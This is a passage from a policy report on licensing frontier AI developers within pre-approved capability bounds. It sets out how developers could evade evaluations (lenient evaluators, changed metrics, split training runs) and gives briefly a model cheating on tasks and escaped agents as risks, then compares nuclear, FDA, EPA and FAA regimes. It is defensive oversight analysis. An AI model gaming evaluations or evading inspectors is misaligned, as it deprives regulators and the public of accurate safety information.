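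This threat works only if someone discovers the mistake. A lenient verifier could go years without a visible failure, since most models, including some with poor safeguards, will not cause a catastrophe in a given year. The bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A merely careless verifier could lose its license but could not be sued for damages over such harm. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early.

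### JPMorgan's new risk model

A developer can also keep the bound but change how capability is measured. JPMorgan Chase did something similar in 2012, according to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

The bank limited its traders' risk with a measure called value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the estimate for its Chief Investment Office, which held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, went over the office's limit of $95 million. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model, and the estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million, well within the limit. The traders then added to their positions.

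In May the bank withdrew the new model and corrected its average figure for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank's own inquiry found that part of the calculation ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility.

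Staff had argued that the old model overstated the risk, and a better model can legitimately give a lower figure. The danger was that the office changed models while it was over its limit, with too little checking. An AI developer near its halt line could make the same argument about a capability test. It could propose a new set of tasks, count certain successes as failures, or recalculate how long the tasks take people. GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed below the specimen license's 12-hour line if evaluators counted its cheating as failure, as METR usually does, but would have crossed it under either of the other two scoring methods.

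A license could require evaluators to run the old and new tests on the same models before the new test counts, and then use the results to convert the halt line. If the developer's current model scored nine hours on the old test and six on the new one, a 12-hour line would become an eight-hour line. The conversion isn't exact, because changing tests can raise one model's score and lower another's, as happened when METR moved to a larger task suite. Until evaluators had enough comparisons, the license could apply whichever result is stricter, though an outdated test would then cause some false alarms.

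### Countermeasures and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy for weak tests is independent elicitation, in which outside evaluators would choose the tools, instructions and computing budget, with the same access as the developer's staff. They could also check their results against the model's daily work at the company. If company logs showed agents regularly completing 20-hour tasks and the official score was eight hours, something would be wrong with the test. But outsiders may have only weeks to learn how to get good results from the model, while the developer has had months. Giving more people full access also makes the model easier to steal.

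The regulator could stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators by assigning the evaluators itself, perhaps at random, and paying them from a fee on all licensees. The FRONTIER Act would not do this, though it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Assignment works poorly if only two or three organizations can do the tests. Evaluators' staff may also hope to work for a developer later, whoever pays them now. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embed would see more than evaluators who visit occasionally, but they would be there under a voluntary pledge.

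Logs of all large training runs would help inspectors detect when a developer splits a model's development across several runs to stay within the bounds. Each entry could record the starting weights, the computing power used and the source of the training data, so that inspectors could add up everything that went into a model. Since the developer writes the logs, inspectors would need to check them against the total capacity of its data centers.

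That comparison is imprecise. The cluster in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips running at 40% of capacity, performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year. If the logs accounted for 90% of that, the missing tenth would be enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the gap could also mean that the chips had run at 36% of capacity instead of 40%. Inspectors would need records for individual chips or shorter periods to tell the difference.

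Employees may notice activity missing from the logs. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A data center engineer who notices an unrecorded run might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper, and the FRONTIER Act has no section prohibiting retaliation.

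The federal bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, which covers theft of a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model. A deliberately weak test is none of these, so an employee who saw one would have little to report that way. A license could protect reports of any suspected breach, from contractors as well as employees. Even then, as Kwon and Casper note, insiders must recognize a problem, understand its regulatory significance and accept the risk to their careers before they report it.

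Unannounced tests make it harder for a developer to prepare a model or hide a tool. Suppose a violation lasts 60 days and a test on any of those days would reveal it. Two tests a year on random dates would have a 30% chance of catching it, and 12 would have an 88% chance. In practice the chances are lower, because the tests run on the developer's computers and staff know when they begin. A full time-horizon evaluation also takes a week or two, which gives the developer time to react. Inspectors could start by making a protected copy of each model and its tools, then run the slower tests on the copy.

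### When a fine deters

A fine deters a developer that weighs only the money if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain from the violation. If regulators detect one violation in five, the fine must be more than five times the gain.

The highest fine in the FRONTIER Act is $10 million per violation per day, and it applies only to a company that defies an emergency order. For breaches of the bill's reporting and verification duties, which are closer to the evasions above, the maximum is $1 million a day. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, or about $178 million a day. The two maximum fines are about 6% and 0.6% of that daily revenue. A company that committed several violations at once would pay more.

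Revenue is only a rough measure of the gain from a violation. The company would keep most of its revenue if it stopped new work, since customers would still pay for existing models, and part of any extra revenue would go toward computing costs. But a few months' lead over competitors could be worth more than the revenue it brings in during the violation.

Suppose a company with $65 billion in annual revenue evades its license for 60 days and earns 10% more than it otherwise would during that time. It gains about $1.1 billion. If losing its license would cost it a fifth of its revenue for six months, the penalty is $6.5 billion.

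| Penalty if caught | Expected cost | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $0.06 billion | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $10 million a day | $0.6 billion | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $10 million a day and a one-in-four chance of losing the license | $2.2 billion | 48% |
| $10 million a day and certain loss of the license | $7.1 billion | 15% |

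Two surprise tests a year, with their 30% chance of detection, would be enough to deter the company if it was certain to lose its license if caught, but not if it expected to keep the license three times out of four. Companies may have good reason to expect leniency, because officials might hesitate to shut down one of a handful of leading developers, especially if hospitals or the government relied on its models. A suspension of a few weeks, or a much narrower license, would be a smaller penalty but a more believable threat.

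Lawmakers could instead raise the fine or tie it to revenue. At a 30% chance of detection, the fine in this example would have to exceed $59 million a day, about six times the bill's maximum. A fine that large would be hard to justify for honest mistakes, which will happen because tests are uncertain. Punishing every inaccurate score severely would also give companies a reason to keep fewer records of their own tests. The heaviest penalties make more sense for concealment, such as leaving a run out of the logs or showing evaluators a different system from the one staff use.

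The FRONTIER Act forbids knowingly false statements in the public reports that accompany newly deployed models, but that rule doesn't mention the confidential summaries on internal use, which matter most to an envelope license. Companies could still face prosecution for false statements in those summaries under general federal law, which makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the government.

### The same evasions under case-by-case review

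Most of these evasions would also be possible under case-by-case review. Volkswagen's cars had been through a form of prior approval. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that manufacturers must certify that their products will meet federal emission standards, and that an Environmental Protection Agency certificate must cover every vehicle sold in the United States. This approval didn't prevent the evasion because it relied on the same test that Volkswagen's software was built to recognize.

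| Method of evasion | Would case-by-case review prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Dividing a large training run | Mostly, if every run needs approval; not if small runs and minor changes are exempt |
| Improving tools or reasoning time | Only if each improvement needs a new approval |
| Testing with little effort | No, though reviewers can demand better tests before they approve the model |
| Choosing a lenient evaluator | No, unless the regulator does the tests or assigns the evaluator |
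| Changing the measure | Partly, because the regulator judges the whole application and not just one score |

Case-by-case review is stronger when evidence is ambiguous. A developer with an unconvincing test result has to wait until it can persuade the reviewers. Under an envelope license that requires proof before a halt, the developer can keep working until someone shows that it has crossed a bound. A license that requires a halt whenever evaluators can't rule out a crossing removes much of this difference.

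An envelope license can give the regulator more control over timing, because it could include a standing right for evaluators to test any system in the company on any day. Under case-by-case review, the developer decides when to apply and which version to submit, and it can prepare that version carefully, as a car manufacturer does before certification. The regulator also depends on the application to learn that a system exists. Kwon and Casper describe the same problem in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, under which officials can demand a developer's code and weights only if they already know whom to ask. A regulator could add unscheduled inspections to case-by-case review, but it would then need staff for both the inspections and the queue of applications.

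## How pre-authorized bounds have worked in other industries

No AI company has worked under a license that authorizes development within set capability bounds, but American regulators already approve some changes in advance for medical software, nuclear plants, factories and rockets. Their record shows what makes advance approval work and how it can fail even when no one intends to cheat.

### Medical AI that changes after approval

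Manufacturers of medical AI often want to retrain their software on new data after the FDA has approved it. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes an alternative that Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device, and if the FDA approves both, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

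FDA officials explained the plan's three components in a webinar on the guidance. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

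One of the agency's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. Retraining makes the system 20% faster with no loss of accuracy, so the manufacturer can release the update. If the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it must make a new submission, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

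A manufacturer will also likely need to file a new submission if an update fails its pass mark or if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. The plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA officials advised manufacturers to list only a few specific changes that they can test.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare every version of a device with the unmodified device, so that small losses can't add up. If a plan compared each update only with the previous one and tolerated a loss of one percentage point of sensitivity each time, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points. An envelope license could apply the same rule to safeguards by requiring that each new version of a monitoring system be compared with the one the regulator approved, using the same attacks.

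These plans are still relatively uncommon. Of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of those were in radiology.

There is even less evidence on results. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The updated version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. This shows that a developer can follow such a plan, but it is a single case, and manufacturers have little reason to publish updates that failed.

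Unlike an envelope license, a change control plan covers only listed changes to a device with a known use, and the manufacturer must be able to say beforehand what each change will do. A frontier developer can't list the abilities its next training run will produce, so it could use this kind of plan for routine work, such as making an existing model cheaper to run, but not for building a stronger one.

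### Nuclear plants and the San Onofre case

US nuclear plants work under two kinds of advance permission, one for running the reactor and one for changing the plant. Each reactor's license contains technical specifications, which include safety limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure. Under federal rules (10 CFR 50.36), if a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. Automatic protection must act early enough to keep the reactor from reaching a safety limit. The safety limit corresponds to the danger line in an envelope license, and the setting that triggers automatic protection corresponds to the halt line.

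Another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets an operator change the plant without prior approval unless the change alters the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Four criteria cover changes that more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction. The other four cover new types of accident, malfunctions with new results, changes to the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the methods used in the plant's safety analysis.

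The operator applies these criteria itself, first screening each change to see whether it needs a full written evaluation, then evaluating those that do. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) gives an average of 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor per year, or about 49,000 in total nationwide. No regulator could review that many changes one by one. NRC inspectors check a sample every three years.

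The best-known failure under this rule happened at San Onofre in California. In 2006 the plant's operator, Southern California Edison, told the NRC that it would use the rule to replace the steam generators in its two working reactors. Steam generators are large heat exchangers that use the reactor's heat to make steam for the turbines. The new ones were the same height as the old, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed about 24 tons more. Edison concluded that it did not need a license amendment. This was normal. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced theirs under the rule, and only six replacements had followed an amendment.

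On January 31, 2012, a tube leaked in the second reactor, Unit 3, and operators shut the reactor down. Edison had finished the work on it less than a year earlier. Inspectors found unexpected wear in both reactors, and some tubes in Unit 3 had been rubbing against each other. Eight of Unit 3's tubes failed pressure tests. The NRC later cited Edison for failing to verify that the design could withstand the flow and vibration inside the generators.

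NRC inspectors had already had a chance to find weaknesses in Edison's reasoning in 2009, when they sampled 35 items at San Onofre, including the steam generator evaluation for Unit 2, and agreed that no amendment was necessary. After the shutdown, NRC specialists read the same documents and found that some conclusions lacked enough support and that Edison hadn't listed changes of method it should have considered for screening. The Inspector General concluded that there was no assurance the 2009 inspectors had been right. Their small sample included the change that mattered, so the weakness was in how closely they examined that change. One senior manager said that the inspection was meant to check whether operators applied the rule correctly, not to find design flaws.

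The inquiries did not settle whether Edison had needed a license amendment. An NRC team found in 2012 that a disputed change of method did not require one, though Edison had given an incorrect reason. The Inspector General objected that the team had relied on approvals of the method for "similar" uses, while the rule refers to the "intended" use. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office said that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the agency would not have approved the design. The acting head of the reactor office said he couldn't tell, because the records might have gaps. Fairewinds, in an analysis hosted by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, alleged that Edison had kept the design specifications unchanged to avoid a fuller review, but the Inspector General's summary makes no such finding.

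The NRC's own review, summarized on the agency's blog (NRC, 2015), led to 17 actions, and one of its topics was better assurance that plants comply with the rule. The Inspector General had also found that NRC staff were late in checking updates to the safety documents operators must keep current. Staff reviewed only five of 21 recent updates within the 90-day target, and nine reviews took more than a year.

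Operators followed their procedures during the halt, and the plant's safety systems performed as expected. Restarting was harder. In October 2012, Edison submitted its case for restarting Unit 2. Eight months later, before the NRC had finished its review, Edison announced that it would retire both reactors.

An AI license would face the same problem wherever it let the developer decide whether a change was important enough to report. Kwon and Casper found that existing AI rules mostly do this. The San Onofre case suggests that inspectors need to examine the substance of a few major changes, not just check that the developer filled in the right forms. The case doesn't show that prior review of every change would be safer overall, because the Inspector General's figures don't compare how the other replacements performed.

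### Emission caps for whole factories

Flexible air permits come closest to an envelope license in purpose. Manufacturers told the EPA that waiting for approval of each change made it hard to compete. Some semiconductor and tape products became obsolete within six to nine months, and carmakers had cut the time to develop a new vehicle from five years to less than 18 months. Starting in 1993, the EPA and state agencies tried permits that approved categories of changes in advance. Each permit applied to a single plant, unlike a general permit.

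A company could add equipment or change its materials without further review as long as the plant's total emissions stayed under a cap. Caps typically covered a rolling 12-month period, with additional shorter-term limits. The company kept a log of its changes and usually had to notify the regulator. A change still needed separate approval if it made the plant subject to new legal requirements or required different monitoring.

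Some of these caps left little room for growth. A common method was to take the plant's average emissions over the previous two years and add 39 tons of volatile organic compounds, which help form smog. An increase of 40 tons would have triggered a major review. A plant that emitted 800 tons a year could therefore increase its emissions by about 5%, or 0.07 doublings, whereas the specimen license allows three doublings of capability.

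In April 2001 the EPA began evaluating six of the pilot permits, according to a memo by Brenner and Benforado. EPA's *Evaluation of Implementation Experiences with Innovative Air Permits* reports that companies used the freedom the permits gave them and that emissions mostly fell.

| Plant | Emissions of volatile organic compounds, tons a year | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 3M, Minnesota | From 4,300 to below 1,000 | Better controls, but also lower production |
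| DaimlerChrysler, Delaware | From 1,400 to below 800 | Mainly cleaner coatings and less solvent |
| Intel, Oregon | From 190 to 56 | Production increased |
| Saturn, Tennessee | From 798 to 580 | Permit also allowed new engine production lines |

Intel made about 150 to 200 changes a year under its permit, while the other companies each made about 20 or fewer. Five of the six plants cut their total emissions, and the sixth cut emissions per unit of production. State and local agencies typically recovered the extra cost of writing the permits within three years, because they had fewer applications to process.

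The caps may have encouraged some of these reductions. A company that cut emissions in one part of a plant gained room to expand elsewhere. The bathtub maker Lasco Bathware reduced its emissions per tub so it could make more tubs under the same cap. A capability bound gives an AI developer no similar reason to reduce danger. A bound on estimated risk might, because better safeguards would let the developer build stronger models within the same bound. But regulators can't yet measure that risk well.

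The evaluation also has limits. The EPA had helped develop the permits it was judging, and it chose plants partly because they were likely to agree to take part. Its teams spent a day or a day and a half at each plant and did not audit compliance. The evaluation had no comparison group, so some of the reductions might have happened anyway. Not every cap was tight. Saturn's reached 1,563 tons at full production, according to the EPA, well above the 580 tons the plant eventually emitted.

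Under two of the permits, the public got less information than usual about certain changes. The EPA's team also left open how regulators should adjust a cap when a permit is renewed, which is when it is hardest to keep bounds from drifting upward. Even so, the agency was satisfied enough to make the approach more widely available, adding plantwide limits to its national rules in 2002 and issuing *Operating Permit Programs; Flexible Air Permitting Rule* (2009).

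Texas had its own flexible permit program, which the EPA rejected in 2010. ENR's *EPA Halts Flexible Permits That Don't Meet Clean Air Act Requirements* reports the agency's objection that a company could combine the emissions of many units under one cap and so avoid federal requirements that would have applied to individual units. A federal appeals court set the rejection aside in 2012. The episode shows that two governments can accept the idea of a cap and still disagree about what one cap may cover.

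That disagreement matters for AI because capability doesn't add up the way emissions do. A factory can offset an extra ton from one unit by removing a ton from another, but an AI company can't offset a model that is dangerously good at cyberattacks by keeping its other models weak. A cap on a company-wide total therefore works for quantities such as computing power or the number of agents, but not for capability.

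### Launch licenses that cover many flights

The FAA licenses commercial rocket launches and reentries. Under its older rules, a company needed a separate license to fly the same rocket from a different site. The Part 450 rules, which took effect in March 2021, let one license cover many flights of a vehicle or family of vehicles from several sites. The agency had issued 14 such licenses by March 2026, when the last of the older licenses expired (FAA, 2026).

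Part 450 mostly limits the danger to the public rather than the design of the rocket. SpaceNexus' *FAA Space Launch Licensing* gives the main limit as 0.0001 expected casualties per mission, or one casualty per 10,000 missions on average. A company can fly a much larger rocket if it shows that the risk stays within that limit, for example because the rocket flies over the ocean.

A limit on the risk of each mission does not limit the total risk. The FAA authorized a record 204 operations in 2025, according to Government Market News' *FAA seeks faster path for launch and reentry approvals* (2026). If every operation had carried the maximum allowed risk, that rate would lead to an average of one casualty about every 49 years. The Department of Transportation expects 10,000 operations a year by 2035, which would mean an average of one casualty a year on the same assumption. A license that limited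 each AI agent but not the number of agents would also leave the total risk unlimited.

During a flight, the operator must end the mission if the rocket passes set safety limits. Between flights, the FAA can suspend or revoke a license if the company hasn't substantially complied with the rules, or if public safety requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) lists a maximum fine of $100,000 per violation per day. In 2024 the FAA proposed fines totaling $633,009 against SpaceX over two launches, a small amount for a company of its size.

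According to the FAA, no licensed space launch has killed or injured a member of the public (Ex Terra's *Industry Critical of the FAA for Space Launch Licensing Delays*), although 50 of the 433 commercial launches between 2000 and early 2023 ended in a mishap (Payload's *The GAO Calls for the FAA to Improve Its Mishap Investigation Process*). The bounds were designed to keep people out of the way while allowing for some rockets to fail. An AI developer can't clear the area like this, because a stolen model or an escaped agent could reach any computer on the internet.

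The broad licenses have left the FAA with much of its case-by-case work, because companies kept changing their rockets and flights in ways that their licenses didn't cover. Over five years, the FAA received 17 new license applications but 179 requests to modify a license, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). Six modifications to one license took 10,747 hours of staff time in a year, the equivalent of more than five full-time staff. Thirteen modifications to another took 6,846 hours.

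The same could happen with AI. If five developers' licenses each took as much staff time as the first of those licenses, the regulator would need about 27 people for modifications alone. Developers change their models far more often than launch companies change their rockets, so a license that described a developer's models and tools in detail would soon need amending. A license that set bounds on results would last longer, if evaluators could measure those results.

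Companies and officials also disagree about how long a first license takes. By law, the FAA has 180 days. Dave Cavossa, the president of an industry group, said that every Part 450 license had taken much longer than this, some by years. The Congressional Research Service counted only two overruns among the first eight licenses. Much of the difference comes from the mandatory consultations before an application, which don't count toward the deadline. The FAA can also pause the 180-day period while it waits for missing information. The specimen license gives a regulator 60 days for a restart review but doesn't specify when they begin, so the regulator could delay a restart in the same way.

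Aerospace America's *Pushing the Envelope* reports that officials and leading launch companies at one event agreed that launch licensing worked much better than it had a few years earlier, though SpaceX sponsored the panel. The government still wants to go faster and is targeting 1,000 launches a year by 2030. The FAA proposed five rule changes in October 2026 and three more in November. One would let operators switch off the ability to abort a flight during certain phases, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. Another would remove hypothetical people from calculations of blast damage.

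Some of these changes may correct needlessly strict rules, but the pressure for them comes mainly from the launch target, not from new evidence that flights are safer than the FAA had thought. Anthropic loosened its own policy in a similar way under pressure from competition and the burden of compliance.

### What carries over to frontier AI

In all four industries, the permit lets a company change what it does while keeping the danger roughly constant. A medical device must remain as safe and effective as the original. A nuclear operator can't increase accident risk by more than a minimal amount without approval. A factory must stay under its cap, and every flight must meet the same casualty limit. The specimen license, by contrast, would let a model's time horizon grow eightfold before it reached the danger line. None of the four regimes is a precedent for approving that much growth in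 the hazard. They offer better support for approving routine changes to models whose capabilities a regulator has already reviewed.

An AI license could copy existing regimes in other industries more closely by requiring safeguards to improve as capability grows, so that overall risk stays level. Whether that would work depends on four conditions, which those regimes meet to different degrees.

| Regime | Stable, measurable quantity | Known relation to harm | Safe way to stop | Inspector with independent data |
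|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI plans | Yes, accuracy on a fixed task | Mostly, through missed and false diagnoses | Yes, by returning to the earlier version | Partly; the manufacturer runs the tests |
| Nuclear plants | Yes for operating limits, less so for design changes | Yes for operating limits | Yes, though the fuel still needs cooling | Yes, but they examine few changes closely |
| Factory emission caps | Yes, tons a year | Mostly, though location matters too | Yes | Partly; the EPA checked the plants' own records |
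| Launch licenses | Mostly, through calculated risk | Yes, the limit is in casualties | Yes before launch, less so in flight | Partly; failures are visible, but operators lead some investigations |
| Frontier AI | Yes for computing power, only partly for capability | Weak | Mostly, for internal work | Only by voluntary agreement so far |

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition on stopping. A developer can shut down a training run and save its progress, whereas nuclear fuel needs cooling for years after a reactor shuts down. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped major work in 2026 and later resumed some of it. The main exceptions are products that outsiders depend on and agents that are out of control without anyone having noticed.

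Measurement is a bigger problem because regulators don't yet have a measure that is both stable and relevant to capability. A ton of solvent is the same amount every year, but a model's measured time horizon can shift when METR changes its tasks. Computing power is a stable measure, but it no longer tracks capability closely.

Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the condition that what is being limited has a known relation to harm. Engineers can calculate what happens to a fuel rod at a given temperature and have decades of experiments to check against. Launch regulators know where people live and can estimate where debris would fall. Any estimate of an acceptable AI capability still depends heavily on guesses, such as the number of attackers. Regulators have little past harm from AI to learn from, and they can't cause harm to calibrate a threshold.

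Lawmakers could do more to change the condition of independent data than any other condition. They could give outside evaluators a legal right to the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them. Access wouldn't be enough without expertise, as San Onofre showed. Inspectors would also need to run their own tests, because if they saw only the results a developer submitted, they could miss a violation for years, as regulators did with Volkswagen.
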